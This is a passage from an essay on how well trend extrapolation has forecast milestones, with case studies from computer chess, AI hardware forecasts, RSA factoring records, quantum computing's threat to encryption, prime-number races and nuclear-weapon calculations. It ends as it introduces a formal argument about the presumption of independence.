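Later forecasters had better data. The best chess program of the late 1960s had a rating of about 1,500, and Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached about 2,250 in 1983, a gain of about 47 points a year. At that rate, a computer would match the rating of Garry Kasparov, the champion in the 1990s, at about 2,800 in 1995. Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion around 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

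The line was straight for a reason that researchers could test. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had versions of Belle that searched to different depths play one another. Looking one move further ahead added roughly 200 points, although the gain shrank as the search got deeper. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% against them. With good pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, each extra move of depth takes about six times as much computing, or 2.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, faster hardware alone adds

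200 / (2.6 × 1.5) ≈ 51 to 200 / (2.6 × 2) ≈ 38

points a year. The observed 47 points lies within that range, so the mechanism and the trend supported each other.

Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov was weaker evidence than the trend in chess programs' performance. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, but a six-game result that close is compatible with either player being stronger by about a hundred rating points. Deep Blue had also lost to Kasparov in 1996. Programs kept improving after 1997, and they are now undoubtedly stronger than human players.

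The threshold was also unusually clear, since the champion had a rating on the same scale as the programs. Chess ratings could not forecast general intelligence in the same way. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had written in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human thought. The machine that beat the champion examined about 200 million positions a second but could not play draughts. No chess rating corresponds to general intelligence, so even a perfect forecast of ratings could not have predicted when machines would achieve it.

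A careful observer could have seen this before 1997, because Thompson's experiments showed that much of the improvement in chess programs came from searching further ahead, which is of little use for understanding a newspaper article. The reason scores are rising matters for AI benchmarks too. Today's models are improving on many different tests at once, which is better evidence of a general ability than a chess rating was, but it doesn't show that they are improving equally fast at everything a milestone requires.

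### Computing power and the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to forecast general intelligence from the trend in computer hardware. He estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and thought human-level AI would come at about the same time.

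The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that performed just over 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second and cost about $5 million. Moravec used a slightly different unit, but his hardware forecast was clearly not too optimistic. AI in 2010, however, was still far below human level.

In 1999, Kurzweil used the same method to predict human-level AI in 2029, combining Moore's law with an estimate that the brain performs around 10¹⁶ operations a second (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). His estimate is a thousand times Moravec's, which adds ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, so his date also depends on how cheap the hardware has to be. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, it will count in favour of the method, but a single correct date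 could also be luck.

Moravec could have defended his forecast by pointing out that computing power grows exponentially, so a tenfold error in his estimate for the brain would move his date by only five to seven years. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the date also depends on things Moravec could not extrapolate, including how fast people learn to design intelligent systems and how much computing such a system needs, given what its designers know. He thinks that people who knew enough could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses, and that people who know too little might fail with far more, which would mean that the brain's computing power is not a threshold.

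Erdil defends reasoning of this kind, though not in reply to Yudkowsky. He agrees that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that it cannot do at all, he thinks the brain is a better guide, because it proves that a certain amount of computing is enough if the algorithm is good. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so learning up to that age takes about 10²⁴ operations. Around 2023, developers began to use more than that to train a single model. He thinks they still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

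He then puts a number on that missing piece. He assumes that developers have so far spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, that finding the right algorithm could take anything up to 10⁴⁵, his upper bound on the computing that evolution used, and that every power of ten in between is equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success is

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

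Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The calculation answers part of Yudkowsky's objection because it treats the missing knowledge as uncertain instead of assuming that it will arrive with the hardware. But the result depends on the upper bound. If the search could take at most 10³⁵ operations, the same formula gives 60%. The calculation is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but measuring hardware can't make it much more precise.

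### How often trends jump

Most of the errors so far came from trends that slowed down. Sudden jumps are a bigger worry for a forecaster who wants to rule out a milestone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, searched for such jumps in 37 technological trends and published its findings in 2020. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record normally rises by 2 units a year and a new machine beats the expected value by 50, the jump counts as 25 years of progress.

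The group found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by an amount that would have taken thousands of years at the old pace. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. There was roughly one jump for every thousand years of trend history, which would give any one trend a 1% chance of a jump in a decade.

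Neither figure is a fair estimate for AI. The researchers mostly chose trends in which they or others already suspected a jump, so the one-third proportion is probably too high for technology in general. The yearly rate has an additional problem. Some of the histories go back thousands of years, to times when records rarely changed, so the rate may be too low for an industry with heavy investment.

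A jump of a hundred years is also too high a threshold for this purpose. If time horizons double every seven months, even ten years of progress in one step would take a model from a 12-hour horizon to more than 800 working years. A two-year jump would upset most current forecasts. In computer chess from 1984 to 2018, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years, but found one of four years, in 2008. That jump came long after machines had beaten the world champion, but a similar one shortly before a milestone would leave no time to prepare.

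### Which quantities extrapolated well

The table includes two simple trend lines that a forecaster could have drawn at the time, for supercomputers and chess.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 28.5 million in 2016 | 24.6 million | 16% too high |
| Clock speed | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | A little over 4 GHz | Almost 7 times too high |
| Two-platter 2.5-inch disk | 14 or 40 TB in 2020 | 2 TB | 7 or 20 times too high |
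| Exascale supercomputer | 2019, from the trend | 2022 | 3 years too early |
| Chess champion's level | 1995, from the trend | 1997 | 2 years too early |
| 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003 | None |
| Human-level AI (Moravec) | About 2010 | Not by then | More than a decade too early |

Forecasts did best when engineers had several ways to keep a quantity rising. Supercomputer builders could use faster chips, more chips or different chips, and chess programmers could improve the hardware, the search or how the program evaluated positions. Clock speed and disk density, by contrast, each depended on a physical relation that engineers could not easily change. But this pattern is easier to see in hindsight. In 1998, transistor density also seemed to be limited by a single obstacle, the wavelength of light.

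AI time horizons resemble the quantities that extrapolated well. A developer can lengthen them with larger training runs, better training data, more reinforcement learning or more computing time per answer. However, most of these require more computing power, so a limit on spending or electricity could slow several of them at once, much as heat limited every chipmaker.

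## The record in cryptography

The chip industry could correct a bad forecast in the next edition of its roadmap. Cryptographers have less room for error, because a key that someone chooses today may have to protect messages for decades, and an eavesdropper can store the messages now and read them once an attack becomes possible. They therefore have to forecast attacks that nobody can yet carry out. Michele Mosca, who works on quantum computing and cryptography, expressed the requirement as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and the attack is z years away, the data are safe only if

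x + y < z.

A hospital that must protect records for 25 years and needs ten years to replace its software has to rule out an attack for the next 35 years.

Most of the record concerns RSA, an encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can read messages encrypted with the key. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so forecasters look at the size of the largest number anyone has factored and how fast that size has grown.

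### Two forecasts from the 1970s

In 1976, the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of no special form with about 80 digits before the end of the century. The next year, Rivest said that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In *Factoring*, Schneier (1995) compared both statements with later results. Researchers factored an 80-digit number in 1985 and a 100-digit number in 1989. In 1994, a group factored a 129-digit number in about eight months, using the idle time of 1,600 computers around the world.

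The 1994 factorization took about 5,000 mips-years. A mips-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second, the nominal speed of the VAX 11/780, a 1977 computer. If Rivest assumed a machine of that speed, the work required had fallen by a factor of eight trillion in 17 years. Faster hardware can't explain any of this, because running instructions faster doesn't reduce the number needed. The fall must come from better algorithms, and perhaps partly from a mistake in the original estimate. Carl Pomerance, who invented one of those algorithms, the quadratic sieve, describes a similar case. In the 1960s, the estimated time to factor 2²⁵¹ − 1 was about 10²⁰ years, and in 1984 researchers factored it with his method.

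Later records make it easier to separate the two causes. According to Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, the quadratic sieve factors a number N in a time roughly proportional to

exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)).

By that formula, factoring a 129-digit number takes about 210,000 times as much work as factoring a 71-digit one, the 1983 record. The actual work grew 50,000-fold, from 0.1 to 5,000 mips-years, so refinements to the method reduced the work needed by a factor of only about four. Nearly all the progress came from using more computing power, mainly because people learned to spread the job over many machines.

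Over the next five years, the reverse was true. Schneier estimated that a 155-digit number, the size of a 512-bit key, would be 100 times harder for the quadratic sieve than the 129-digit one, which implies 500,000 mips-years. In August 1999, a team coordinated from Amsterdam factored a 155-digit number with only 8,000 mips-years because it used a newer method, the number field sieve. According to Schneier, mathematicians in 1989 would have said this method would never be practical.

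| Records | Growth in work with the old method | Growth in work actually done | Saved by better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 digits (1983) to 129 (1994) | 210,000-fold | 50,000-fold | About 4-fold |
| 129 digits (1994) to 155 (1999) | 100-fold | 1.6-fold | About 60-fold |

The record grew by about five digits a year in both periods, so the chart of record sizes does not show that the cause of the growth changed.

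### Brent's line

Brent also published a forecast that we can now check. For the number field sieve, the logarithm of the work is roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of digits. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and so should the cube root of the record size. Brent fitted such a line to records from 1964 to April 2000:

D^(1/3) = (Y − 1928.6) / 13.24,

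where D is the number of digits and Y is the year.

| Digits | Length in bits | Year from the formula | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 512 | 1999.7 | August 1999 |
| 200 | 663 | 2006.0 | May 2005 |
| 232 | 768 | 2010.0 | December 2009 |
| 240 | 795 | 2010.9 | December 2019 |
| 250 | 829 | 2012.0 | February 2020 |
| 309 | 1,024 | 2018.1 | Not yet, as far as is publicly known |

Only the rows after 155 digits test the formula, because Brent used the 155-digit record to fit it. His forecasts were accurate to within a year for the rest of the decade, but later ones were eight or nine years too early. The 250-digit factorization still seems to be the public record, while the formula gives about 408 digits for October 2026.

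Brent gave the 2018 date only "for what it is worth". He calculated that faster hardware alone would add three or four digits a year, while his trend line implied six or seven. He thought the recent improvements in algorithms were unlikely to be repeated. A forecaster who counted only on hardware would have expected the record to reach 250 digits between 2023 and 2031, so the actual date fell between the two forecasts.

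The slowdown after 2009 probably has more to do with effort than with mathematics. By the theoretical formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 250-digit number takes about six times as much work as factoring a 232-digit one. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in about four years, but the record took ten. The 2020 team used about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), while the 2009 team used almost 2,000 on slower processors.

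According to AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, each record depends on how much hardware people are willing to pay for. Between 1990 and 2010, the computing used for records grew about ten-thousandfold, somewhat less than the growth in what a fixed sum could buy. After that, people had less reason to spend the money. RSA Laboratories ended its factoring contest in 2007 and withdrew a $100,000 prize for a 1,024-bit number. The end of the contest can't be the whole explanation, since the 232-digit record came two years later. The US standards agency NIST also told federal agencies to stop signing documents with 1,024-bit keys by the end of 2013, so breaking one in 2018 would have affected few users.

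The public record is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. By the same theoretical formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 200 times as much work as the 250-digit number, or more than half a million core-years. An intelligence agency might pay for that much computing, though no university would.

### Advice on key lengths

Schneier's long-range forecast was much worse than Brent's. He expected the length of the numbers people could factor to double every decade, but it took 26 years to get from 129 digits to 250. Even so, his advice on keys was good. For 2015, he recommended 2,048-bit keys against attacks by a large company or a government, and nobody is known to have broken a key of that length.

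His recommendations were safe because he assumed that mathematicians would learn to factor ordinary numbers as quickly as numbers with a special form. That would have made a 1,024-bit key ten thousand times easier to break. They haven't learned to do this, but the assumption left a large margin for surprises, much as METR's deliberately high ceiling did.

Rivest made his own key-length recommendations in 1990. His middle estimate for 2010, which assumed an attacker with $25 million, was 631 bits, but academics factored a 768-bit number in December 2009. Schneier had called Rivest's figures "much too optimistic". A key of 1,754 bits, Rivest's high estimate for 2010, would still have been safe.

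### Checking an extrapolation from 512 to 1,024 bits

Engineers usually estimate the resources needed for a larger factorization by taking those used in a completed one and multiplying them by the growth that theory predicts. In early 2003, Shamir and Eran Tromer drafted a design for TWIRL, a special-purpose factoring machine, with settings extrapolated from 512-bit numbers. They estimated that $10 million of hardware could complete the main step for a 1,024-bit number in a year. Later that year, Lenstra, Tromer, Shamir and colleagues checked those settings in *Factoring estimates for a 1024-bit RSA modulus*.

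The number field sieve searches for "relations", pairs of numbers whose prime factors all lie below a chosen bound. A higher bound makes relations easier to find, but the method then needs more of them. The draft's bound was just under 2²⁸, which requires up to 29 million relations. Nobody could run the full search, so the team calculated how many relations it would find. They tested the calculation on more than 100 billion numbers of the kind the search would examine, and the results agreed well with it. With the draft's settings, the search would have found only about 150 complete relations, plus a few hundred thousand partial ones, some of which could be combined.

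The extrapolation went wrong because it started from 512-bit settings whose bound was already well below the best one. This did little harm at 512 bits, since the work required changes slowly near the optimum, but at 1,024 bits the extrapolated bound fell where the work rises steeply. In one of the team's calculations, which counted only complete relations, the best bound was 2⁴⁷. A bound of 2⁴⁰ required about five times as much work, and 2²⁸ required more than 10¹⁵ times as much.

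Shamir and Tromer raised the bound in their final design, which made the job more expensive, but they also made the machine more efficient, so the total cost estimate hardly changed. Lenstra and colleagues warned that the estimate was still unreliable because nobody could predict how many partial relations would combine. The full computation was too large to run, so they could test only one part of it.

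### Known attacks and unknown ones

Forecasting is easier when researchers already know how an attack would work and only its cost is uncertain. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. An attacker breaks it by finding a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint. In October 2012, Jesse Walker of Intel estimated the cost of finding a collision with a published method. He assumed that the attack would take 2⁶⁰ SHA-1 computations and that computing would keep getting cheaper. He estimated a cost of $2.77 million in 2012, about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018.

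Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced a collision in February 2017. They estimated that the most expensive part of the computation would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000 on rented machines, depending on the rate. Walker's trend gives about $260,000 for that month, so his forecast was good, but partly by luck. The attack took about 2⁶³ computations, roughly eight times as many as he had assumed, but graphics processors made each one much cheaper.

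Forecasters can't account for an attack that nobody has thought of. Some encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and g^x in a finite number system. In June 2012, a Japanese team used about 900,000 core-hours to solve it in a 923-bit field of small characteristic, meaning one built from a small prime such as 2 or 3. In early 2013, Antoine Joux and a rival group in Dublin developed much faster methods, and in May Joux solved the problem in a 6,168-bit field with about 550 core-hours.

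Between 1984 and 2012, the record for such fields had grown by about 28 bits a year. At that rate, the jump would have taken almost two centuries, by the same measure AI Impacts uses for other technologies. This exaggerates the general advance, because the largest records were for fields with a convenient structure. But cryptographers still had to stop using small-characteristic fields, including some that designers had considered secure for decades.

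The new methods did not carry over to factoring, or to the elliptic curves and large prime fields that most other systems use. AI Impacts found no single advance in factoring worth much more than five years of earlier progress. Nobody could have told from the 2012 records which of these related problems was about to become easy.

### Quantum computers and the number 21

In 1994, Peter Shor published an algorithm with which a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Such a computer stores data in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and a large enough one would break RSA encryption. The obvious measure of progress is the largest number a quantum computer has factored, which was 15 in 2001. Google's Craig Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, argues that it is still 15, because the experiments reported to have factored 21 relied on shortcuts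 that amount to knowing the factors in advance.

Gidney compared the circuits for the two numbers. Most of the cost of Shor's algorithm comes from multiplying by a series of constants and keeping the remainder after division by the number being factored. For 15, with 2 as the starting value, the constants are

2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Multiplying by 1 takes no work. Multiplying by 2 is almost free here, because it comes first and its input is always 1. Multiplying by 4 only rearranges the bits, because 15 is one less than a power of 2. For 21, the constants are

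2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4,

and every multiplication after the first is expensive. By Gidney's count, the circuit for 15 has 21 entangling gates, the operations that link two qubits, while his circuit for 21 has 2,405.

Today's quantum computers make about one error per thousand gates. If errors are independent, the circuit that factors 15 runs without an error about 98% of the time, and the circuit that factors 21 only 9% of the time. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key requires billions of gates, so a computer without error correction would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

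Error correction spreads the data of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) allots 1,352 physical qubits to each logical qubit in active use. Engineers have to build in most of this overhead before they can factor even a small number. After that, doubling the length of the number takes only about twice as many logical qubits.

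Gidney, posting as Strilanc, gave an example in an online exchange with xscott. If the number of qubits doubles every year, the largest number factored stays the same for about eight years. Its length in bits then doubles every year, and a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 in about year 15. Counting back from 2,048 bits gives 16 bits in year 8, 128 in year 11 and 1,024 in year 14. A quantum computer would pass ordinary computers' current record of 829 bits little more than a year before it broke RSA-2048.

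If the number of qubits grew tenfold each year instead, quantum computers would break RSA-2048 after about five years. The factoring record would look the same at either growth rate for the first three years, but at the end of them the attack would be 12 years away at the slower rate and two years away at the faster one.

*Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing* (Jaques, 2025) puts dates on such a path. Jaques assumes that qubit counts double every 18 months and that an attack on RSA-2048 needs about 20 million qubits. Under these assumptions, quantum computers factor 77 in 2032, overtake today's ordinary computers at factoring in 2049, and break RSA-2048 in 2052. At the growth rate of Google's chips from 2022 to 2024, that break would come in 2088. The cryptographer Bas Westerbaan concludes that anyone who waits for factoring records will be too late, and that even a 32-bit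 factorization would leave uncomfortably little time before RSA-2048 is broken. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has compared waiting for such records to expecting a small nuclear explosion.

Small demonstrations can also produce false alarms. The QDay Prize offered one bitcoin to whoever solved the largest problem with Shor's algorithm on an existing quantum computer. In 2026, the organisers awarded it for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key. Gidney reports in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026) that a programmer then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got indistinguishable results, because guessing works about as well as a quantum computer on problems this small. The organisers accepted the criticism.

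### What specialists measure instead

Gidney recommends watching whether error correction works, and especially whether larger codes are more reliable than smaller ones. In 2024, a Google experiment tested the surface code, a widely used design that arranges qubits in a grid. Errors fell as the code grew, and the logical qubit was more reliable than the physical qubits that made it up.

*Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) gives a longer series of measurements from the same research group. The group stored one ordinary bit on a quantum chip and measured how long it lasted.

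| Year | Physical qubits | Half-life of the bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | About 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

An exponential through the 2014 and 2023 values gives less than one second for 2024, so a forecaster would have been wrong by a factor of about 10,000. In Gidney's simple model, the lifetime is

L = C × λ^q,

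where q is the number of qubits, λ measures their quality and C is a constant. If λ is 2 and q doubles every year, the lifetime is C × 2^(2^t) after t years, which grows much faster than an exponential. Particular obstacles can hold it back for a while. In 2023, cosmic rays and similar events kept disabling the chip, and the lifetime leapt when engineers dealt with them.

Even this measure is hard to extrapolate directly. Forecasters do better when they track the number of qubits and their quality separately, then calculate what the two imply together. By Gidney's rule for the surface code, quadrupling the physical qubits squares the logical error rate. The best rate in 2024 was 10⁻³ per round of error correction, and his design for breaking RSA-2048 needs 10⁻¹⁵. At constant quality, that takes about 25 times as many physical qubits per logical qubit. Gidney expects qubit quality to stop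 being a barrier by about the end of 2030, and people can check that forecast long before anyone breaks RSA.

Sceptics give more weight to the factorizations that quantum computers have not achieved. In *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, Cook fitted curves to the results for 15 and 21, counting 21 despite the shortcuts used to factor it. If the length of the numbers that quantum computers can factor grows by a constant amount each decade, RSA keys are safe for 20,000 years. If it doubles every decade, they are safe for about a century. He then assumed that a quantum computer would factor a 1,024-bit number by 2035 and drew a steeper curve through all three points. On that curve, quantum computers should already be factoring 40-bit numbers.

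Cook admits that extrapolating from two data points is ridiculous. His steeper curve also leaves out the initial overhead of error correction. In Gidney's example, a quantum computer on course to break a 1,024-bit key in 2035 would still have factored nothing larger than 15 by 2026, so the lack of progress since 2001 is weak evidence either way.

In the online exchange, xscott called Gidney's position evasive. The complaint is partly fair, because someone who expects no visible progress for years can't be proved wrong by a lack of progress. But the claim that larger codes make fewer errors could have been proved wrong in 2024 and wasn't. That result doesn't show that engineers can build a machine thousands of times larger. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* argues that the timing still depends on correlated noise, real-time error decoding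 and keeping many qubits stable, which better circuits can't solve.

### A threshold that keeps falling

An attack also gets closer when theorists find a way to do it with fewer qubits. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), the number of physical qubits theorists thought necessary to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. Gidney and Ekerå estimated 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). Using the same hardware assumptions as that paper, Gidney's 2025 estimate was 897,864, which he rounded up to a million.

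Part of the reduction came from an unexpected mathematical result. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits, because the intermediate results are that long. In 2024, three French researchers found a method that uses only about half as many qubits but roughly 1,000 times as many of the most resource-intensive gates. Gidney eliminated most of the extra gates, implemented the rest in less space and stored idle qubits more densely.

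He also accepted a longer computation, about five days instead of eight hours. The 2019 design needs 6.7 million qubit-days and the 2025 one needs 4.5 million, a reduction of only a third. The number of qubits is still more useful for estimating when an attack will be possible, since an attacker can wait five days but must have enough qubits. With Jaques's 18-month doubling, needing 20 times fewer qubits moves the date from 2052 to about 2046, without any change in the hardware.

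Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. In 2026, several groups changed them:

- *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes neutral atoms and more compact error-correcting codes. With 26,000 qubits, breaking a common elliptic-curve key could take a few days, and RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long.
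- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for RSA-2048. Their cat qubits are superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Nine of the ten authors work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops such qubits.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with Gidney's, because they depend on hardware that nobody has demonstrated at the required scale or quality. The cat-qubit design needs qubits that avoid one kind of error for about 100 years, far longer than anyone has measured. If they last only an hour, the estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) raises similar doubts about superconducting designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits, which need connections between distant qubits that nobody has yet demonstrated.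 In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson found one such estimate entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details. His main worry was that the codes are harder to engineer.

The 2026 results therefore lowered the estimated requirements for breaking encryption more than they improved the hardware. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in April that neither company behind that spring's main results had hardware that could break encryption, but that such computers may be years away rather than decades. Google and Cloudflare have sped up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Gidney had already endorsed NIST's draft timetable for discouraging vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. He did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress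 being slow."

Pappalardo and colleagues also propose an intermediate test, a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem that ordinary computers can already solve. Their test uses every component of the attack on RSA-2048 but needs only 6,656 qubits. If qubit counts double every 18 months, quantum computers would pass this test about two years and eight months before they could break RSA-2048. That is more warning than factoring records would give, but much less than the ten years the hospital needs to replace its software. The eavesdropper would also already have the hospital's older records.

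## When a heuristic argument can stand in for a test

A hospital that must keep its records secret for decades can't test its encryption against computers that nobody has built, so it has to rely on an argument. Direct evidence is usually more reliable than argument, but for one question in number theory, theory gives the right answer even though every value computed so far suggests the wrong one.

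### A reversal that no computer has reached

Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, so that π(10) is 4. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime. Adding up these densities gives an estimate of π(x):

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t.

The estimate, li(x), is slightly too high. *Prime Number Races* lists the excess at each power of ten from 10⁸ to 10²², and it grows at every step, from 753 to 1.9 billion. Revers (2025) reports in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)* that computers have confirmed that π(x) is below li(x) for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. But in 1914 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that the two change places infinitely often, so it would be wrong to conclude from this record that li(x) is always larger.

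The explanation goes back to Bernhard Riemann, who argued in 1859 that li(x) really approximates a slightly larger quantity than π(x). That quantity also counts the square of each prime as half a prime, its cube as a third, and so on. The squares alone make the excess about √x / ln x. Dividing the actual excess by that amount gives

(li(x) − π(x)) / (√x / ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 × [sin(γ₁ ln x)/γ₁ + sin(γ₂ ln x)/γ₂ + …].

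The 1 is the steady excess from the squares. Each term in the brackets is a wave, and the γs are fixed numbers (14.13, 21.02, 25.01 and so on) that come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. This form of the formula depends on the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved, but Littlewood's theorem does not depend on it.

π(x) overtakes li(x) wherever the waves add up to less than −1. The largest wave never falls below −0.14, so even if the biggest waves all reached their lowest points together, it would take 21 of them to cancel the 1. They rarely line up so well. But the waves shrink so slowly that their combined depth has no limit, and Littlewood proved that they line up well enough again and again.

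Computation could not show this because the waves move with ln x. At 10¹⁹, ln x is only 44, and the slowest wave has gone through fewer than 100 cycles, so ten billion billion confirmations are much weaker evidence than they seem. *Primes in prime number races* (Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance, 2018) cites a calculation by Rubinstein and Sarnak that π(x) is ahead on about one part in four million of the logarithmic scale, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and that the γs have no simple relations with one another. With a proportion that small, it is not surprising that computers have found no example.

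The theory also fits the computed values better than the trend does. If the formula is right, the excess divided by √x / ln x should fluctuate around 1. At the powers of ten from 10¹⁴ to 10²², it stays between 0.91 and 1.38. A reversal requires this ratio to fall below zero, and unlike the excess itself, the ratio isn't growing.

Littlewood's proof didn't show how large x must be before π(x) first overtakes li(x). Stanley Skewes found the first upper bound in 1933, 10^(10^(10^34)), by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have since added up millions of computed waves and proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The claim that this is the first time is only heuristic. Revers calculated an approximate sum for x up to 10³²⁰, on a scale where a reversal needs a positive value. The sum is +0.02 near 10³¹⁶ and −0.03 near 10¹⁹⁰, which is a narrow margin, and he warns that his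 plots may miss the highest points.

### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942, while physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and whether the fusion would then spread through the whole atmosphere. They could not safely settle this by experiment, but Hans Bethe calculated that it would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first explosion.

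"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. Burning can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, and the paper finds that the losses are greater at every temperature. It still recommends further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Tests of bombs up to about two thousand times as powerful as the first have since confirmed its conclusion.

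Physicists were less successful at predicting the yield of the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Lithium-6 turns into tritium, which fuses readily, when a neutron hits it. Fast neutrons also break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, but the designers had treated lithium-7 as almost inert, even though it made up more than half of the lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

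The ignition argument only had to show that energy losses exceed gains, so it would hold despite any error smaller than the gap between them. Bravo's designers needed an accurate total. They added up the reactions they thought mattered, and leaving one out was enough to make the total wrong. A missing reaction could also have invalidated the ignition argument if it had released enough energy, which was a good reason to ask for more experiments.

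### Ciphers that nobody can test in full

AES-128, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Confidence in the cipher comes largely from attacks on weakened versions. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers can beat exhaustive search when there are only seven. Against all ten rounds, the best attack published by 2011 is about four times faster than exhaustive search.

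Lattice encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers, depends more heavily on extrapolation. To break it, an attacker has to find a very short vector in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. By a standard estimate, the cost of the best known method grows with the dimension n as

2^(0.292n).

For the smallest version of the scheme that NIST adopted in 2024, n is about 400, so the formula gives roughly 2¹¹⁷ operations. In 2021, researchers solved a 180-dimensional problem in 52 days on one machine with four graphics processors. Breaking the NIST scheme would be 2⁶⁴ times harder, according to the formula.

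Testing the formula on small problems shows whether it describes the known method, but can't rule out a better method. In 2008, the best exponent for methods of this kind was 0.415n. By 2016, mathematicians had reduced it to 0.292n, which makes a 400-dimensional problem 2⁴⁹ times easier. Checking the 1,024-bit factoring design exposed bad settings, but likewise could not have revealed an unknown attack.

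A previously unknown attack broke SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. Its designers intended the smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES-128. In July 2022, weeks after NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of its selection process, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke that version in about an hour on a single processor core. An hour at a few billion cycles a second is about 2⁴³ steps, so the designers' estimate was too high by a factor of very roughly 2⁸⁵.

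SIKE's basic design had been public for eleven years, and the known attacks behaved as expected. But SIKE required users to publish extra points on a curve, and cryptographers had suspected for years that these might be a weakness. Castryck and Decru exploited them using a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew.

### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to make such arguments precise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a common rule. If someone knows the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, a reasonable estimate is

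P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

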